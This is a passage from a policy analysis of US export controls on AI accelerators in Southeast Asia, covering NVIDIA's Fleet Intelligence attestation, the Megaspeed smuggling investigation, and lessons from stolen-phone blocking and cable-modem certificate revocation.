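| Ownership and use | Operators would have to be named under the planned law | Government tracks deployment within Singapore | No clear public record |
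| Help for BIS | Offers to confirm details on request | Offers to facilitate US checks | No clear public record |

On these tests, Singapore looks strongest and Malaysia is improving from a low base. The blanks for Thailand and Indonesia could mean weak enforcement, or only that reporters and US officials have paid them less attention. Even a strong score doesn't guarantee much, since Megaspeed is based in Singapore.

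### The five-country licence

The November 2026 rule that restricts remote access also added a separate requirement for a US licence to export, re-export or transfer specified advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of those countries. BIS decides each application individually. Fedasiuk called Brazil the outlier, but noted that it has looser rules on disclosing who operates a business.

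The requirement doesn't apply if the final recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the seller reports each month's shipments by the first business day of the next month. The reports must identify the parties and their ultimate parents.

If an American cloud company and a Malaysian neocloud each want 1,000 B200s for neighbouring buildings in Johor, the American company's supplier can ship the chips and report the sale afterwards, while the Malaysian neocloud has to wait for a licence. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, expected companies with Chinese links to face "delays of months" for new projects, and noted that lenders hold back when a borrower can't say when its chips will arrive (CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*).

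The exemption makes some sense for enforcement, because US prosecutors can reach a company in Texas far more easily than one in Johor. But the location of a provider's headquarters is only a rough guide to its honesty, and the exemption covers an American provider that attests none of its chips but not a careful Malaysian one that attests them all. The American provider must still obey the separate limits on renting computing power to companies from restricted countries.

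The words "within one" could matter a lot for second-hand chips. If the neocloud that bought 1,000 used H100s and its broker were both Malaysian, the sale would probably now need a US licence. BIS could ask for attestation and revocation results with the application, before the buyer paid, though nothing suggests that it does so yet.

A smuggler can respond by moving to a sixth country. BIS can add more countries to the rule, and Fedasiuk thought the US government might want to look at others. Norway and South Africa appeared in an early press report of the rule but not in accounts of the final version, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

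### How Fleet Intelligence works

NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that all neoclouds outside the United States, not only those in these five countries, will have to use Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA described it as a way for customers to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits" (Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*).

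NVIDIA first presented the project as an optional maintenance service that would help data centres spot overheating, failing parts and wasted power. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each GPU server. The agent sends data on the server's condition to a service that NVIDIA runs, but it can't change the server's settings. NVIDIA has made the agent's source code public and says operators can save sample output on their own machines to see what it collects.

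Fleet Intelligence can attest Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not Hopper chips such as the H100. For an H100, NVIDIA therefore relies on data from software running on a server the neocloud controls, with no fresh signature from the chip to confirm it.

That is a serious gap for older fleets. A neocloud that wanted to hide a diverted H100 could try to feed the agent false information, which would take some skill, or it could simply leave the agent off the server. Fleet Intelligence monitors only the machines that have it installed, so NVIDIA would have to compare enrolled chips with its sales records to notice that any were missing. It could do that fairly easily for chips it sold directly to the neocloud, but it might not know which chips to expect if they had passed through several resellers.

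NVIDIA also plans to keep visiting customers' sites to verify that products are where they should be. These visits could cover the H100s, at least if staff used attestation instead of reading labels.

According to NVIDIA, Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Calculating the share of GPUs in non-US neoclouds that it covers would require knowing how many of the 100,000 belong to those companies and the total number of GPUs in non-US neoclouds, which NVIDIA hasn't published. Many of the covered GPUs may belong to American firms such as Lambda, a neocloud that was among the early users. It is also unclear how many are Hopper chips that the tool can't attest.

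One customer, Megaspeed, bought more than $4.8 billion worth of NVIDIA chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal. At an assumed $40,000 per GPU, that would be 120,000 GPUs, which exceeds the tool's stated minimum coverage worldwide.

TecnoAndroid (2026) notes that the number of GPUs covered doesn't measure how well the tool works against diversion. It adds that NVIDIA hasn't given a deadline for the requirement or explained how it will verify locations in audits. The company also hasn't disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. NVIDIA hasn't said whether it could revoke a chip's certificate after a failed check.

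The last omission matters most for provider refusal. Only NVIDIA and perhaps BIS can act on failed checks that NVIDIA keeps to itself, but if NVIDIA revokes the certificates of chips it confirms were diverted, every cloud that checks for revocation can act too. NVIDIA would need to investigate before revoking a certificate, because a chip can fail an integrity check just because it has an old driver.

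### NVIDIA's customer list

NVIDIA could already put pressure on neoclouds more simply, by no longer selling to them. In 2026 it reportedly cut its list of authorised customers in Asia by more than half. It sent staff to data centres, verified contracts and interviewed end users, and kept the companies that passed, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. It aimed to exclude shell companies that existed to forward hardware to China.

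A customer removed from the list hasn't necessarily broken any law. It may have poor paperwork, or its own customers may refuse to speak to NVIDIA. The cut shows that NVIDIA will give up some buyers under pressure from the US government. It is unclear how much revenue NVIDIA lost, because shell companies may have been small and other buyers were probably waiting for the same chips.

According to The Vanguard USA, the Financial Times also reported that NVIDIA had told its cloud partners to cap Chinese customers at 49% of new business. That is just under the 50% share at which BIS treats a restricted-country company as a data centre's primary user. The cap is out of date because the remote access rule now requires a licence above 757 H100s, whereas a neocloud that added 2,000 could have offered 980 of them to Chinese customers under the cap.

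### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, which runs data centres in Malaysia, is the best-known test of what a supplier's ban can do. US authorities are investigating whether it smuggled NVIDIA chips to China. Megaspeed denies it, and nobody has proved it in court.

Singapore's police and customs began looking into Megaspeed and other firms in February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. US officials made an on-site check at Megaspeed in June, with Singapore's help. That month, NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on NVIDIA's no-sale list, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

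The US government blacklisted Megaspeed about 17 months later. Until then, the company could keep using the chips it already had. One of its units was still renting space in Malaysia at the time of the blacklisting.

A public warning might have put those chips out of use sooner. The landlords that cut ties with Megaspeed did so after a US investigation or a US blacklisting. Landlords and lenders can't act on NVIDIA's own list unless NVIDIA shares it. Anyone who attested the machines would see revoked certificates, but in June 2025 NVIDIA had evidence that a customer had obstructed an inspection and no proof that any particular chip had been diverted, so revoking billions of dollars' worth of chips would have been hard to defend.

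Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows how difficult it can be to enforce export controls on chips held in overseas data centers. It split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and went on to buy about $2 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Singapore police were also investigating the company. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

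In sworn Senate testimony on 3 December, Huang conceded the smuggling, confirmed the no-sale decision, and said he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024". Senators pressed him on a November 2025 interview, five months after Teter's decision, in which he had said NVIDIA had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Huang replied that NVIDIA's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips.

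The hearing didn't establish whether Megaspeed had smuggled anything. Huang said he didn't believe it had diverted chips but acknowledged that it may have been smuggling them in 2025. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* points out the tension between these statements. According to KIOS, Teter had testified to two House committees the day before, and lawmakers said afterwards that he had contradicted Huang and left them doubting how rigorous NVIDIA's compliance was. These are politicians' accounts of a closed session, so they are weaker evidence than the public testimony.

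Huang also told the senators that NVIDIA had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026)). This goes further than helping customers through an audit, because somebody at NVIDIA would have to look for missing chips and act when they found any.

### A neocloud that needs chips and one that doesn't

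Losing future supply is a powerful threat only to a company that wants more chips. Suppose two non-US neoclouds each own 1,000 H100s, and NVIDIA has revoked 40 at each because someone diverted them. The prices are those assumed earlier for the second-hand purchase.

The settled neocloud plans to run its H100s until they wear out and buy nothing more. If it faces only a fine, the earlier break-even figure applies, so refusing pays only if its chance of being caught is above 64%.

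The growing neocloud faces the same fine but also wants 1,000 B200s next year. Assuming each would make $2,000 a year after loan payments and running costs, a two-year ban would cost it another $4 million. Refusing to host revoked accelerators is then more profitable if the chance of discovery is above about 19%.

The threat weakens once the B200s arrive. NVIDIA could prolong it by splitting a large order into several deliveries and asking for fresh attestation and revocation results before each one. The checks take minutes, so this would be little trouble for an honest neocloud, though more for one with Hopper chips in ordinary mode.

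| Sanction | Neocloud that needs next year's chips | Neocloud that has all it wants |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA stops selling to it | Can't expand with NVIDIA chips, except through resellers | Barely affected until it needs replacements |
| BIS refuses a five-country licence | Can't lawfully get the chips | Affected only if it sells or moves old ones |
| "Future export restrictions" for missing the February deadline | Risks its next order | Barely affected |
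| Entity List | Loses supply, and probably lenders and landlords | May lose lenders and landlords |
| Fine for hosting smuggled chips | Likely to pay, to protect its supply | May ignore it if it has no assets BIS can reach |
| Local disclosure law | Must report its chips | Must report its chips |

The Entity List looks like the best American tool against the settled neocloud, even though it formally restricts what others can supply. DayOne ended its contracts with Megaspeed's unit because it needed investors and lenders, not because it needed NVIDIA's chips. A settled neocloud that rents its building and has a large loan is exposed to the same kind of pressure. One that owns its building outright and serves customers who don't care about US sanctions is much harder to pressure.

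The US government can also put pressure on the country where a neocloud operates. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions as well as Entity List designations. Import restrictions could hurt a country's manufacturers over the behaviour of a few data centres, so they would give that country's government a strong reason to act against a neocloud settled there. However, they would be far out of proportion to a case involving 40 chips.

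Most neoclouds eventually need new GPUs, because old ones fail and customers want faster ones. But an owner that expects to replace its fleet in 2029 may not worry much in 2026 about a ban that could be lifted by then. Others may switch from NVIDIA to another supplier, or buy through a reseller that doesn't vet its customers. In either case, Fleet Intelligence gives NVIDIA no extra leverage.

Neoclouds with mostly Chinese customers face a choice between those customers and NVIDIA's chips. *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* (Okun and Viterale) quotes Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who summed up the US message as "you can't have Chinese customers, period" if you want American chips. The rule is less absolute, since small rentals don't need a licence. But if Chinese companies provide most of a neocloud's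 revenue, losing NVIDIA may hurt it less than losing them, at least for a few years.

### Sovereignty and backdoors

Southeast Asian governments have objected to these measures less than one might expect, and there is no clear public sign that any of them has opposed Fleet Intelligence itself. Singapore asserts its sovereignty by refusing to enforce foreign export controls, but its offer to help with US checks removes much of the practical conflict. Johari described Malaysia's view as a commercial one, in which a data centre that wants American GPUs has to follow American rules.

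Their complaint is more about unequal treatment and missing information. The exemption for US-headquartered companies favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google over local operators in Singapore. Malaysia says it can't monitor chips if Washington won't tell it who buys them. A shared list of buyers and serial numbers would provide that information and also help US investigators. The unequal treatment is harder to fix without exempting foreign companies that pass equally strict checks.

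Another concern is that a neocloud in Malaysia or Germany would be sending information about its machines to a US company. TecnoAndroid lists this data transfer among the practical questions for European providers, along with customer checks and the records they must keep for audits. A neocloud can read the public source code to see what data leaves its servers, but the code doesn't control what NVIDIA does with the data afterwards or what a US court or agency could order NVIDIA to hand over.

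China objects much more strongly. A foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, and the commerce ministry said the November rule could disrupt semiconductor supply chains and hinted at retaliation, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*. In May 2025, the commerce ministry had warned that companies carrying out US restrictions on Huawei's chips could violate China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. If the ministry took the same view of the new rule, a neocloud with business in both countries might have to break one country's law to comply with the other's.

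That danger is greater for checks on customers than for checks on chips. A neocloud that turns away a company because it is headquartered in China is clearly applying a US restriction to that company. China might also object to a neocloud quarantining revoked GPUs if the US government issued the revocation list, but it would have a harder time showing discrimination against a Chinese firm, because the quarantine treats all customers alike.

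NVIDIA has again denied that there are backdoors, and it can also point out that the agent only reads data. This answer was more convincing when customers could choose whether to install the agent. According to The Decoder, software experts told Reuters that a chip's location can be verified without weakening its security.

It also wouldn't cover revocation, since data from a read-only program could still be used as grounds for revoking a chip. NVIDIA could reduce this worry by publishing its grounds for revocation in advance and letting a party outside the company hear appeals. For a neocloud in Jakarta, it would help if that party were also outside the United States.

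## What phone and cable operators' refusal of blocked devices shows

There are no results from cloud providers on refusing revoked accelerators, but mobile operators have refused stolen phones for more than twenty years, and cable companies check a modem's certificate before connecting it. Some companies in both industries don't run these checks.

### How operators block a stolen phone

Every mobile phone has an International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI), a 15-digit number that identifies the handset. The SIM card identifies the subscriber, so a thief can't get around a block on the handset by changing the SIM.

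When an owner reports a phone stolen, the operator adds its IMEI to a database called an equipment identity register. The phone sends its IMEI when it tries to connect, and the network refuses the connection if the number is in the database.

Operators can share these numbers through a registry run by GSMA, their trade body. According to GSMA's *SG.18 Device Registry Specification and Access Policy* (2026), most entries concern lost or stolen phones, but some concern broken or faulty ones. Operators download the list and decide for themselves what to block. A phone stolen in London will therefore fail to connect in Bogotá only if the British operator uploads its number and the Colombian operator acts on it.

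Most operators do neither. GSMA's *Mobile Device Theft* (2025) reports that 130 of about 800 operators take part, and that some of those choose to admit phones stolen in particular countries. Participation has barely grown since 2019, when a presentation by Li put the number at more than 120. Cost was an early obstacle. In RCR Wireless' *GSMA updates database to track stolen phones*, GSMA's then chief executive called the cost of local databases "prohibitively high".

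An early British case resembles the revocation of a smuggled batch of accelerators. In February 2002 thieves stole 26,000 Samsung phones, Samsung supplied their identification numbers (IMEIs), and the phones were barred from connecting. But only two British networks, Orange and One2One, could block phones by IMEI, according to The Register's *Call for tougher action, in Samsung stolen phone wake* (2002). Vodafone and Cellnet had only just agreed to start.

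In 2006 Britain's mobile networks promised to block stolen phones across all networks within 48 hours. A study the next year found that all five beat a target of blocking 80% in that time (axxxr, 2007, *Study Shows Mobile Phone Barring Works*). Despite the title, the study measured how quickly operators blocked phones, not whether thefts fell.

### Colombia's registry

Colombia has gone further than most countries. Since 2011, its operators have had to block phones on a national list of lost and stolen handsets and admit only phones on a second list of lawfully imported or purchased handsets. The regulator, CRC, later added other grounds for blocking, such as invalid or duplicate IMEIs.

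CRC's *Resumen ejecutivo del Estudio de Impacto del Marco Regulatorio 2015* (2019) summarises an evaluation by outside consultants. They found that blocks on the newer grounds led to a statistically significant reduction in blocks for theft, though the summary doesn't give its size. Their regression controlled for the exchange rate, changes to phone contracts and the number of registered phones. Operators reported costs that peaked at about 508 pesos per user in 2013, roughly a quarter of a US dollar. The consultants thought that even a marginal effect on theft would justify a cost this low.

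The evaluation counts blocks, so it misses thefts that nobody reports to an operator. It also tests the effect of adding new grounds for blocking to an existing system, so it can't show what blocking stolen phones had already achieved.

*Ensayo y error* (Castañeda, 2020) compares the registry's figures with police reports. Castañeda wrote it for Fundación Karisma, a Colombian group that had already criticised the registry on privacy grounds. The table gives his estimates of the share of Colombia's phones stolen each year.

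| Year | Registry | Police reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2.43% | 0.091% |
| 2014 | 2.55% | 0.084% |
| 2015 | 1.93% | 0.092% |
| 2016 | 2.26% | 0.109% |
| 2017 | 2.38% | 0.220% |

The registry's figures show no clear trend, while the police figure more than doubled between 2013 and 2017. Castañeda had no comparison group either, so theft might have risen faster without the registry. But if blocking had cut theft sharply, the registry's figures should have shown a decline.

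GSMA also thinks the Colombian system made no meaningful difference and imposed heavy costs. GSMA isn't neutral, because it runs the international alternative, but its conclusion matches Castañeda's figures.

### Where the stolen phones go

The best evidence on what happens when only some countries block stolen phones comes from London. The Metropolitan Police gave Apple and Google the IMEIs of about 4,000 stolen phones and asked where they had reconnected. About 75% appeared to have gone abroad, with 28% going to Algeria and another 28% to China or Hong Kong, police official Darren Scates told MPs (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

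Scates thought the phones were probably going abroad because British networks block them fairly well, while few operators in Africa and Asia use GSMA's list. This is plausible, but the sample shows only where the phones went. His colleague James Conway mentioned another reason, that smartphones are hard to get lawfully in some countries. Stolen phones might sell well there even if Britain blocked none. To separate the two explanations, the police would need to know where stolen phones went before British networks began blocking them.

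Blocking stolen phones at home did not stop the trade in them from growing. Owners reported about 80,000 phones stolen in London in 2024, up from 64,000 in 2023. Thefts fell by around 15% in the first months of the following financial year, and the police attributed the fall to their own enforcement.

Criminal gangs paid £300 to £400 for a stolen phone that cost £1,000 to £1,300 new. Part of that discount presumably reflects blocking, but the gangs would also pay less because the phone was used, might be locked, and had to be smuggled out of the country.

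Some people get around blocking without a smuggler. GSMA describes users who swap a blocked phone with someone in another country whose operators don't share the same list. Each phone then works in its new country.

Theft can also move between companies in one country. Dion Price runs Trustonic, which sells software that locks phones remotely. He told the MPs that thieves take six to nine months to work out that they can't resell one company's phones, and then steal from its competitors until those companies adopt the locks too. He said one customer in Mexico had been losing 35% of the phones it sold on credit to theft, fraud and unpaid loans, and that Trustonic cut this to under 1% in 18 months.

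Price has a product to sell. His figures are also better evidence about kill switches than about refusal, because Trustonic's locks make a phone unusable, while a network's refusal only stops it from connecting. The movement he describes is still a reasonable warning for cloud providers, because if three neoclouds in a city began to check for revoked accelerators, a broker could offer the chips to a fourth.

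### Closing the gap from the centre

The police wanted Apple and Google to refuse cloud services to any phone reported stolen, wherever it was. Most smartphones worldwide use the two companies' services, so the companies could block stolen phones globally, which hundreds of operators had not done. The police first asked in October 2023, and by June 2025 neither company had agreed. MPs were still pressing for it in October 2025, according to the BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*.

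Apple's representative, Gary Davis, said criminals might report other people's phones as stolen in order to blackmail the owners. More than 1,000 people a month already tried to impersonate Apple's customers to get their data or delete their accounts. He also said that blocking might not affect the market for spare parts. The MPs were unconvinced, and one suggested that Apple profited from replacement sales and from stolen phones that reconnected to its services.

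NVIDIA is in a similar position to Apple because it runs the status service for its own chips. But Apple can refuse to activate a phone when the phone contacts its servers during set-up, whereas an H100 can start work without NVIDIA's approval.

Mobile companies have also considered building protection into handsets for places where networks wouldn't block stolen phones. According to GSMA, they studied several designs between about 2005 and 2008 and concluded that none would be a complete solution. The designs needed backdoors that criminals could abuse, thieves might collude with shop staff, and it was hard to prove who owned a phone. NVIDIA has raised much the same objections to kill switches.

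### Changed numbers and mistaken blocks

An IMEI is much weaker than a cryptographic key, because the network has to accept the number a phone reports. Manufacturers are supposed to prevent anyone from changing it, but authorised repairers in some countries needed tools to restore the original number after a repair. Criminals obtained such tools or wrote their own. Some set every digit to zero, which got past certain operators' registers.

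In 2002, Britain made reprogramming a phone's IMEI a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The GSMA understands that only two other European countries, Lithuania and Latvia, passed similar laws.

If a criminal copies a lawful phone's IMEI onto a stolen one, an operator that blocks that number may also cut off the lawful phone's owner. Colombia's registry recorded about 508,000 blocks for duplicate IMEIs in the first ten months of 2018.

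Most of Colombia's mistaken or unnecessary blocks probably happened simply because nobody had registered the phones. From 2014 to October 2018, CRC's figures show about 11.2 million entries for unregistered phones and 5.7 million for stolen ones. These totals include phones that operators later unblocked. Castañeda argues that the system mostly punished people who hadn't completed its paperwork, and he sees no clear sign that this reduced theft.

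By contrast, Vodafone told the police that it saw no significant abuse of phone blocking in Britain and that it could unblock a falsely reported phone. That is reassuring about malicious reports, but Vodafone was describing its own system and didn't give an error rate.

### Cable modems and their certificates

Cable modems are technically closer to accelerators than phones are, because they prove their identity with certificates. The procedure is part of DOCSIS, the standard for internet service over cable television networks, which is managed by the industry research body CableLabs.

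The manufacturer installs a certificate in each cable modem. When the modem comes online, it sends that certificate and the manufacturer's own to the cable company's equipment, which follows the chain to a trusted root, as Excentis' *Certificates and different PKIs in DOCSIS 3.1* explains. The equipment must confirm that the modem's certificate is valid before authorising the modem, according to CableLabs' *Protect Your Data and Your Network Devices*.

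DOCSIS 3.0 added two ways to check whether a certificate has been revoked. The cable company's equipment can download a list of revoked certificates or check a single certificate through OCSP, which NVIDIA also uses. But a company can leave both switched off, according to *DOCSIS 4.0 Security*. A company that uses the list chooses how often to refresh it.

European networks have had a separate root certificate, which the testing company Excentis manages. Excentis' undated notice *Revoked EuroDOCSIS manufacturer certificates* says that no public revocation service exists for these networks. Each cable company has to mark a revoked manufacturer's certificate as untrusted on its own equipment.

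Excentis warns cable companies not to reject a revoked certificate until they have upgraded any modems that depend on it, because otherwise their customers will lose service. A company that follows this advice knowingly accepts a revoked certificate until the upgrade is done. A cloud provider would face the same problem if NVIDIA revoked an intermediate certificate that covered thousands of lawful chips.

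The main criminal use of a fake modem is to get service without paying. A cloned modem uses the identity of a paying customer's modem, and if the cloner has also extracted the private key, the certificate check alone won't detect the clone. Revoking the certificate would stop the clone but also disconnect the customer.

*DOCSIS 4.0 Security* credits DOCSIS 3.0 with preventing hacked modems from requesting services they weren't entitled to, but attributes this to better protection of the process that configures modems, not to revocation. The cable industry has a working procedure for refusing blocked devices, but there are no clear public figures on how many cloned modems cable companies found before or after they introduced certificates.

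Cable companies lose money when they serve a cloned modem, so they have a commercial reason to reject it. The standard still lets them skip the revocation check. A neocloud would usually lose money by rejecting a revoked chip, so it seems even less likely to turn on an optional check.

### How far the comparison holds

| | Phones | Cable modems | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse | About 800 mobile operators | The cable company serving the address | Clouds, marketplaces and landlords, with no full count |
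| Price of one device | About £1,000 to £1,300 for a typical target | Usually less than a phone | Often tens of thousands of dollars |
| Proof of identity | A number the phone reports | A certificate and key | A certificate and key, if the chip can attest |
| What the provider loses by refusing | A possible subscriber | Little, if the modem is a clone | Rent, often on its own machine |
| Use without a provider | Wi-Fi only | Almost none | Full computing power |

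The most important difference is that a revoked accelerator doesn't need a public network. It works as well as before in its owner's building, while a blocked phone loses calls and mobile data and a rejected modem can hardly do anything.

Price, however, could make refusal a stronger deterrent to accelerator smuggling than to phone theft. A thief pays nothing for a phone and so profits even from a heavily discounted sale, but a smuggler has to buy accelerators first. If a smuggler pays $30,000 for an accelerator and refusal lowers its resale price to $25,000, the smuggler loses money. This would deter smuggling only where buyers care whether cloud providers will host the accelerators.

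Cloud providers that attest their chips should see far fewer altered identities than mobile operators do, because a chip's identity is harder to alter than a phone's. Smugglers would more likely avoid the check altogether.

Most mobile operators haven't joined GSMA's registry, although they lose only a possible subscriber by refusing a stolen phone. Neoclouds would have more to lose by refusing revoked accelerators, so participation in a voluntary scheme would probably be no higher.

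Colombia's experience is also a good reason to keep a list of diverted accelerators narrow. If providers refused every chip missing from a registry, they would turn away many lawful ones whose owners had lost the paperwork or never registered them.

Second-hand dealers could hold revoked AI accelerators for a waiting period, as Britain's phone recyclers do with blocked phones. Under a 2010 code, a recycler that receives a phone by post and finds it on a blocklist holds it for up to 28 days so that the owner can recover it or the seller can clear its status. After that, the recycler must dispose of the phone in a way that keeps it off the market. However, a dealer that knew a chip was smuggled would need BIS's permission even to store it.

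The evidence is too limited to predict how much refusal would deter smuggling, or what share of revoked chips would move to providers that don't check. The phone figures come from a crime with different costs, and nobody has properly separated the effect of blocking from that of other changes. Castañeda blames part of this on Colombia's failure to set clear goals and measures before it started blocking phones. Anyone who introduces refusal for accelerators could avoid that mistake by first recording second-hand prices and counting the revoked chips at providers that will check and at those that won't.
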